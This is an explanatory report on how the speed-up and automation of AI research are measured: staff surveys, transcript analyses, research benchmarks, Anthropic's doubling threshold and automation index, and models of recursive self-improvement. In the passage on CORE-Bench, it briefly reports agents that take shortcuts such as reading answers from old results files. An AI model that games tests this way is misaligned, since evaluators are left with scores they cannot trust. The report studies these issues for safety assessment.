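Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. If computing power stays fixed, making labour four times as fast multiplies that speed by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Redwood estimates that better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

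Redwood made this calculation in response to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's tests and risks. In it, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity uplift, and claimed that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one observed. Redwood disputes both numbers. Its own guess for labour acceleration is about 1.55, which would make progress about 18% faster. It calculates that a labour acceleration of 5.3 would double the pace of progress, whereas Anthropic's claim seems to imply about 40.

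The exponent matters a great deal here. Redwood calls 0.55 uncertain and regards anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible:

| Exponent on labour | Speed of progress with fourfold labour acceleration | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

In this formula, a requirement of 40 corresponds to an exponent of 0.25, just outside Redwood's range. The two sides may be closer than that suggests, because they may mean different things by "uplift". If the staff's figure of four corresponds to a labour acceleration of 1.55, ten times the observed uplift is 15.5, and the exponent is about 0.33. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic may have been referring to its survey results rather than a well-defined quantity, and asks the company to clarify.

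The answer would affect forecasts. If Redwood's author came to believe that labour acceleration at Anthropic was fourfold, his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3 years.

Kwa's result also looks smaller after this conversion. A labour acceleration of 2.8 makes algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. So, on fairly generous assumptions, an eightfold rise in code can be consistent with AI progress that is only about 50% faster.

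### Asking the staff

Anthropic got its fourfold figure for Mythos Preview by asking employees. In a survey about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, staff estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, or a doubling, according to the newsletter *The Memo* (2026). METR (2026) notes that this survey had fewer than 20 respondents, while the Mythos Preview figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic hasn't published the wording of the Mythos question, so outsiders can't tell which kind of uplift the staff had in mind.

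METR ran its own, larger survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. It asked them separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more valuable their work had become). METR asked about value in three ways, including how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need as a replacement.

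| Survey | Respondents | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, productivity | Under 20 | 2 (median) |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, productivity | 130 | About 4 |
| METR, speed | 349 | 3 (median) |
| METR, value | 349 | 1.4 to 2 (medians of three questions) |

METR expected AI to increase the value of work less than its speed. A researcher can have AI build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard may add little value to the project. For a company that wants to know whether its research is accelerating, the question about value is more useful, though respondents find it harder to answer.

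Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR leans towards thinking they were more accurate because they knew how badly developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect. METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample wasn't representative.

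The trend in these estimates may be more reliable than their size. Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 a year later. Someone who always exaggerates by a similar factor will still report the direction correctly. But the 2025 figure relies on memory, and people who expect AI to keep improving may remember their earlier gain as smaller than it was.

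METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, define it carefully, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. A manager who decides what to spend on AI tools may know better what the team would lose without them.

### Asking whether AI could replace a colleague

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, rather than how much it sped up research.

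METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this evidence. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. An employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who thought there was none, so the survey couldn't show that the probability was very low. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening sentence that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. A heading above the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

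Five of the 16 initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Following up only on the higher answers can make the final result look safer, even if nobody applies pressure. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

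METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Its more general objection, which applies to any survey of this kind, was that research could go much faster without AI replacing every researcher, for example if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

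Anthropic surveyed 18 employees in the same way about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time the company didn't follow up on the answers, though it suspected follow-up would have lowered the numbers.

### Reading the transcripts

Logs of people's work with AI avoid some of the problems of relying on memory and opinion. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. An AI model used a shortened version of each transcript to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work. METR instructed the model to ignore abandoned work and any effort that was necessary only because the staff used AI.

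METR measured the time people actually spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was working in several sessions at the same time. Dividing the estimated time by the actual time gave a time saving of 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person.

METR checked the AI's estimates against 34 estimates by staff. The AI's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's and tended to be too long. The staff's daily guesses of the time saved were also lower than the calculated figures. METR's check doesn't validate similar methods that use less information. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the effort behind pull requests from only their diffs and descriptions, and warned that METR's validation did not apply to its numbers.

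Anthropic had Claude estimate the time saved in a much larger sample, 100,000 conversations on its Claude.ai app. Claude estimated an 80% reduction, so the tasks would have taken five times as long without AI. These figures all concern time saved on assisted tasks, the first of the four meanings. METR regards its own figure as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff have become.

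People choose which tasks to give to AI, so the transcripts contain the tasks they expected it to help with and leave out the rest of the day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20 hours instead of 8, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

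Amdahl's law is easy to misapply here because p is the share of time spent on the task *before* AI. The researcher spends half her time coding now, but without AI the same coding would take 80% of her time (16 hours out of 20). Using 50% for p gives an overall speed-up of 1.6, while using 80% gives the correct 2.5. Anyone who combines a speed-up with a survey of how people spend their time has to know whether the survey came before or after AI.

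The second problem is that even the 2.5 holds only if the researcher would have done all 16 hours of coding by hand. People now attempt tasks that they wouldn't have done without AI. For one METR employee, this was true of three and a half out of eight pull requests, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. Suppose his transcripts contain work that would have taken 100 hours by hand, and he finished it in 10. That looks like a tenfold speedup. But without AI he would have done only 53 hours of that work, so AI saved him 43 hours and gave him some extra tools that he wouldn't have spent 47 hours building. If the extras are worth a tenth as much per hour as the rest, the real gain on these tasks is about 5.8-fold.

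Transcripts capture the use of parallel agents, which METR's trials missed. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others mostly ran one. Developers in the 2025 trial worked on one task at a time, which could hide the benefit of running several agents. The value of the additional tasks again determines whether this benefit is real.

### Testing for a doubling

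Anthropic's policy threshold of doubled progress, described earlier, applies to the fourth meaning, the speed of AI progress. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic explains that the acceleration must be attributable to AI. Faster progress from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count.

The company first checks whether its models are improving faster than before, because if they aren't, AI can't be causing a large acceleration. It measures this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It fits one straight line to the scores of its earlier leading models and another to the scores of its later ones, then divides the second slope by the first.

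For Mythos Preview, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. The overall pace appeared to have roughly doubled or more, so the first step could not rule out an acceleration. The measurement was uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for the new model and because a single model strongly influenced the second line.

Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the test, because it believed the gains came from causes other than AI-assisted research. It argued in part that any help from AI must have come from earlier models, not Mythos Preview. Redwood Research thinks this implies the opposite, because if weaker models had already sped up the research, a stronger model should speed it up even more.

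Anthropic reached the same conclusion about later models. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5's research abilities were on the expected trend line, and in July it found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for AI-attributable acceleration. The overall pace of progress is fairly easy to calculate, but the part caused by AI depends on how fast the company would have progressed without it. No company can observe that, so people with firsthand knowledge of the research have to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

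### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A one-off doubling would matter less than a process in which each better model makes the next improvement come faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It means that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

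return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

The first quantity compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this quantity at one. They estimate the third at about 6.5, using data on how ECI scores rise with computing power, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

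To estimate the figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and there was no clear evidence of any uplift. For 2026, they use the staff's fourfold estimate, although they think it is very likely too high. By their count, ECI rose 16 points over the same period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

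This is only moderately reassuring, because reasonable changes to the inputs reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the average gain of 9% per point. The gain may also have risen recently. If the first eight points brought no uplift and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain was about 19% per point. Other corrections would lower the gain. The fourfold figure describes what people think AI does for their own work, while the condition concerns all research effort, including computing power. With Redwood's guess of 1.55 instead, the gain would be less than 3% per point.

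In a separate note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. An acceleration could also stop if AI improves only some parts of the training process and the remaining parts limit overall progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. It may fill many baskets on the first day and then leave the rest of the tree to people. A company that measured its uplift on that first day would greatly overestimate its later gains.

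The current speed of progress is also an unreliable guide to the strength of the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which small gains can begin to compound before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast without compounding. A test like Anthropic's, which starts with whether the pace has increased, could therefore miss the start of compounding. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment to measure the benefit of extra capability. A company could give some teams the newest model and others its predecessor, and compare how much each group's research advances.

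## Which tests cover research rather than coding?

Such an experiment would show what a better model adds to research, but only a company with many research teams could run it. Giving a model a piece of research and looking at the result is easier. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, rather than coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. The tests that go beyond ordinary coding cover different parts of research, from making a training program faster to answering a question that has no published answer.

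### Improving a fixed score

RE-Bench, the source of some of METR's eight-hour tasks, consists of seven problems in machine learning engineering. In one of them, the worker has to make a program that adapts a language model to new data run as fast as possible without changing what the program does. An automatic grader computes the score. When RE-Bench came out in 2024, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Later models are much stronger, but the comparison shows that the winner can depend on the time limit. An agent that finds the easy improvements in minutes will look better in a short test than in a long one.

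MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In one competition, the goal is to predict how quickly different parts of an mRNA molecule, the kind used in some vaccines, break down. The grader scores each submission with the competition's own formula and compares the result with the scores of the people who took part. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions.

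*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) puts both benchmarks in a large group of tests in which a program checks the result against a measure fixed in advance. Such tests are easy to repeat and, apart from the grading faults described earlier, objective. Agents now do very well on some of them. In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect reported that agents had beaten its human baseline at training a small language model quickly. But these tests don't require agents to decide what to aim for.

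### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic runs a similar test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

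These figures don't show how long a person would need for a 52-fold speed-up. If the speed-up grew in proportion to the hours worked, a 52-fold speed-up would take 13 times as long as a 4-fold one, or 52 to 104 hours. If every 4 to 8 hours of work multiplied the speed by 4, it would take 11 to 23 hours (4^2.85 ≈ 52). And if the easy improvements come first, a person might need months or never reach it.

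The measured speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code is. If Claude cuts a program's running time from 52 minutes to one, that counts as a 52-fold gain, but the same final version would count as only a 13-fold gain if the original had taken 13 minutes. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up.

The 52-fold speed-up applies only to the part of a research project spent waiting for this code to run. By Amdahl's law, if that part is a quarter of the project, the whole project becomes just under a quarter shorter. The test is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much faster research becomes, since all models start with the same code and have to pass the same checks.

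In April 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious test, in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

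Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project, while Kirgis and colleagues list it among the tasks that a program can score. Both are partly right, because the agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could always check whether an idea had worked. The human comparison is uneven, because two people working 40 hours each would have put in only a tenth as many hours as the agents. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which could mean that some of the agents' methods suited the test better than the underlying problem.

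### Reproducing published results

In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper. It has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results, such as how accurate a model was. The grader compares the answers with the correct values. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the best system scored almost the maximum.

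Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined agents' logs to check whether such scores were genuine. In the 45 tasks of the hardest version, they found 15 errors and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an old results file. The best scores stayed high after they corrected these faults. One agent got all 39 tasks in the new set right, and several others missed only one. On 19 further tasks, mostly from fields such as physics and engineering, two of twelve set-ups got everything right. Current agents can rerun published analyses, but their scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 scored 95% with one set of software and 51% with another.

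Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study in which people reproduced results from 20 papers, with or without an agent. An agent cut the time by about half. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the person had finished.

In the same study, Nadgir and colleagues had five agents state how confident they were after each task. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. This weakness matters in research because researchers have to decide which results to trust, and a completion rate doesn't show it.

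PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because the agent doesn't get the original code. It has to write its own from the paper's text and obtain similar results. An AI judge marks the work against a long list of requirements that the benchmark's developers wrote with each paper's authors. In an early comparison on three papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 27%, while the best attempts by machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work.

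In both benchmarks, somebody has already chosen the question and shown that the experiment works, so an agent that fails to get the published result can conclude it made a mistake. When an experiment fails in new research, the researcher doesn't know whether it was done wrong or the idea was bad.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tried to test this kind of judgment separately. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude had investigated an open problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It then showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked them to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won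 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

These cases were all chosen because the researcher could have made a better choice. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, its proposals would beat the researchers' more than half the time overall only if over two-thirds of all decisions were detours. The 64% is therefore not evidence that the model has better judgment than the researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

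Nobody carried out the models' proposals, either, so the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where the model's would have led. A 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues describe, was stronger in this respect. AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they outperformed human experts. But they did not have to come up with ideas themselves.

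### Answering an unpublished question

A whole project requires many such decisions in a row, and the early ones affect the later ones. Some developers have tested AI on whole projects by submitting AI-written papers for peer review. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider such evidence weak. Experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, suggest that a second round of reviewing would reject about half the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

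Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was whether one can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect that a certain kind of model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

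The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty computing environments and writing complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the paper on personality scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on tabular data scored 1, both clear rejections.

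Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, but the logs show that they went wrong by testing these ideas on small or artificial datasets and soon giving them up. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had tried to build could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

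AI reviewers that the agents could consult raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same problems appeared, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days.

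Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have made the negative result more likely. The original authors had worked for months, and the study had no human control group, so it doesn't show whether a person could have written an acceptable paper in six days.

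Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of experiments and data and to the reasoning, not to the number of experiments, and that the Opus agents left much of their budget unused. This reply is convincing for these two projects, but it doesn't show how the strongest models would do. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

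### Tasks from researchers' own work

Another way to avoid artificial tasks is to use work that an organisation needs anyway. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models on its own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that scored highest on its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't build leading models, so the result is more informative about research and analysis than about training models. A model fails whether it needs one more correction than an employee or produces nonsense, so the result also doesn't show how far the models fell short.

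OpenAI has much more data on real tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It uses this term for an AI system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' sessions with coding agents succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose in several of the groups between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

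So even if the agents had succeeded at every task of this length, they would have done fewer than half without help. If success falls with task length, their 50% horizon for unassisted work must have been under eight hours, compared with an estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's test tasks.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used the same chart to argue that AI is not close to improving itself without people. He counted only successes without intervention, and by this standard the agents succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while he would have expected around four hours based on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on other benchmarks. The agents' results for July were similar to their average for the whole period.

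OpenAI's claim and Naam's can both be true, because OpenAI defines a research intern as working with human direction and Naam is interested in work without it. His evidence is a good reason not to interpret "a few days" as days of independent work.

The 16-fold gap is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If this means a researcher who already knows the code, a 15-minute task might take a newcomer between 75 minutes and four and a half hours, based on the ratios of 5 to 18 that METR found in its own repository. METR's horizons are based on newcomers' times, so this difference could explain much or even all of the gap. A researcher may also interrupt an agent because she has changed her mind, so an intervention doesn't always mean the agent needed help. And if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved, success rates could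 stay level even though the agents were getting better. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate more high-level work. Naam acknowledges that he isn't comparing like with like.

Anthropic reports a more favourable figure from its own staff's sessions: in May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing corrections on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Here too, a Claude model judged the outcomes. In one session, an engineer asked Claude to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. The task was open-ended because nobody knew the cause, but it was easy to check whether the crash still happened. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no equally clear way to tell whether a result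 was good enough to publish.

### Judgment, slow feedback and unclear goals

The designs differ most in how much they leave for the worker to decide:

| Design | Judgment required | Time before the worker sees results | Unclear criteria for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, MLE-bench and Anthropic's training-code task | How to raise a given score | Usually minutes or hours | No |
| CORE-Bench and PaperBench | How to repeat a given experiment | Hours or days | No |
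| Anthropic's next-step test | One decision | The worker never sees any | Partly, because a judge decides with hindsight |
| Kirgis and colleagues' projects | Almost everything except the question | Up to six days | Yes, experts decide |
| Real sessions at OpenAI and Anthropic | Shared with the user | Mostly minutes or hours | Partly, but OpenAI leaves out uncertain outcomes |

None of these tests covers slow feedback well. A company may need months to find out whether it chose a good research direction, while the longest project here lasted six days. A six-month test of a model's choice of direction would be expensive, and the model's successor would probably be in use before developers had the result.

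How much this matters depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the related argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently excelled at, where persistence pays off because there are many easy gains. If they are right, tests with a fixed score cover much of the work that matters, and an agent could contribute a great deal without writing an acceptable paper.

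Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. But incremental work also requires judgment, because a company can't scale up every small improvement, and one that raises a small model's score may do nothing for a large model. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. As ideas become easier to produce and test, more depends on choosing among them, the part of research these tests cover least.

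## Can the automation of AI research be tracked directly?

A research benchmark covers only selected tasks, so even a perfect score doesn't show how much of a company's research is already done by AI. Measuring that requires describing the whole job, judging how much of each part AI performs, and adding up the results. In 2026, Epoch AI tried this from outside the AI companies, and Anthropic tried it with its own records.

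### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks each involves. Its nearest equivalent to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", a job with 15 tasks. One of them is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI researcher does. Economists can't use such a broad task to tell which parts of the job AI has taken over.

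Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that each cover one part of the research cycle. "Run", for example, can start with a benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. It has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It divided work that requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, more finely because people disagree about it.

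Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far it thinks current AI automates it. The table shows these automation levels, with invented examples for the task of monitoring a training run:

| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts |
| 1 | Gives occasional help that doesn't change how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
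| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the warning signs |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | AI investigates the causes that the engineer suggests and drafts a fix |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | AI watches the run, finds a fault and proposes a restart |
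| 5 | Does everything with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault and restarts the run by itself |

Suppose an agent notices that a model's errors are rising, traces the problem to damaged data and prepares to restart the training run from an earlier copy. An engineer reads its report for five minutes and approves the restart. This is level 4, because the agent did most of the task and a person checked the result. It would be level 3 if the engineer had told the agent where to look at each stage. If she approves every restart within seconds, the rating is less clear, because the agent still needs her approval but she contributes almost nothing.

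Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and invites researchers to correct them. The levels are also ordered but not equally spaced, so averages can mislead. Ten tasks at level 3 average 3, and so do six tasks at level 5 and four at level 0, even though in the second case AI would do six tasks alone and play no part in the other four. The share of tasks at each level is more informative than the average.

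A fixed list of tasks also becomes outdated as the work changes. One of Epoch AI's example tasks is writing a memo that summarises the main results. AI systems may have other ways of passing results to each other, so this task could disappear without AI taking it over. People also take on new tasks, such as reading agents' logs.

The most serious caveat is that AI may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A system might try ten thousand variations of a training method without forming a hypothesis about any of them. A rater would still rate the automation of "forming hypotheses" as low, even though the research was going ahead without people. A list of human tasks would then understate automation where it had changed the research most. Epoch AI says its list would at least need updating in that case.

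For now, the list is probably most useful for interpreting other evidence. When a benchmark score rises, we can check which of the sixty-odd tasks the benchmark covers. Epoch AI also suggests asking researchers how much AI helps them with each task, or using the list to classify logs of AI use inside companies.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic soon applied the levels to its own work. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented three kinds of figures: how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. For the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

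The calculation uses records of work from Slack messages and other internal Anthropic documentation, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic's models then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale. Work reaches level 4, which Epoch AI and Anthropic call "leads", if Claude can do most of it from a general request while a person supervises. To reach level 5, Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

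In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3. Claude did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Unlike diffs, Slack messages can show who asked for what and who decided. But they only capture work as people chose to describe it. An engineer who writes "Claude fixed the crash" may have spent an hour steering it, and a researcher who thinks through a problem on a walk leaves no message. If staff increasingly give Claude its instructions in Slack, the records will also contain more AI-led work, even if Claude isn't doing more of it.

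Using Claude as the rater adds another source of error. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Most of the work is rated level 3, just below the boundary, so a lenient rater could change the result considerably. If Claude moved one in ten of those ratings up to level 4, the 26% would become about 32%. To check for leniency, Anthropic could ask the people who did the work to rate a sample of it without seeing Claude's ratings. Comparing February with August would also require the same model to rate both months with the same instructions.

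Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor figures such as the index and could run this kind of check.

As with AI's share of merged code, some of the rise to 26% probably comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. So even if every rating is right, the rise doesn't mean that people handed over a quarter of their work.

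### How weighting changes the share

Like a completion rate, a share of work depends on how much each piece counts. The following invented research team uses AI for three kinds of work in a month:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Hours per task without AI | Total hours | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 40 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Experiments | 10 | 12 | 120 | 3 |
| Plans for new research | 2 | 60 | 120 | 2 |

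AI leads 40 of the 52 tasks (77%), but these tasks account for only 40 of the 280 hours (14%). Tasks at level 3 or above make up 96% of the total by number and 57% by hours.

Weighting by hours seems more sensible, since a plan that takes 60 hours is a larger piece of work than a one-hour fix. It still leaves open whose hours to use:

| Weight | Share of work at level 4 |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 77% |
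| Hours needed without AI by someone who knows the project | 14% |
| Hours needed without AI by a newcomer, who takes five times as long for fixes and twice as long for everything else | 29% |
| Hours people now spend, if AI cuts each fix to six minutes and each experiment to six hours | 2% |

The last row shows why an index shouldn't weight tasks by the hours people actually spend on them. As AI gets better at leading a task, people spend less time on it and its weight falls towards zero. A company could automate one kind of work after another and see little change in its index. Weights based on the hours tasks would take without AI don't have this flaw, but somebody has to estimate those hours, which introduces errors.

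Counting tasks avoids the estimates but makes the result depend on how the rater divides the work. If the team recorded each experiment as four tasks (designing, coding, running and analysing it), the total would rise from 52 tasks to 82. The share led by AI would fall from 77% to 49%, even though nobody had changed how they work. Epoch AI's list would have the same problem if someone used it to calculate the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, because dividing coding into more tasks would give coding more weight.

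A company can reduce the problem by dividing the work the same way for years and publishing results for several weightings. If the share of work led by AI rises under all of them, the choice of weights can't explain the trend.

### Time, staff, computing power and money

Several of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose avoid rating tasks altogether. They use information that a company already has, or could collect without deciding what counts as AI-led work. Five of them are especially relevant to the extent of automation:

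| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes | Existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
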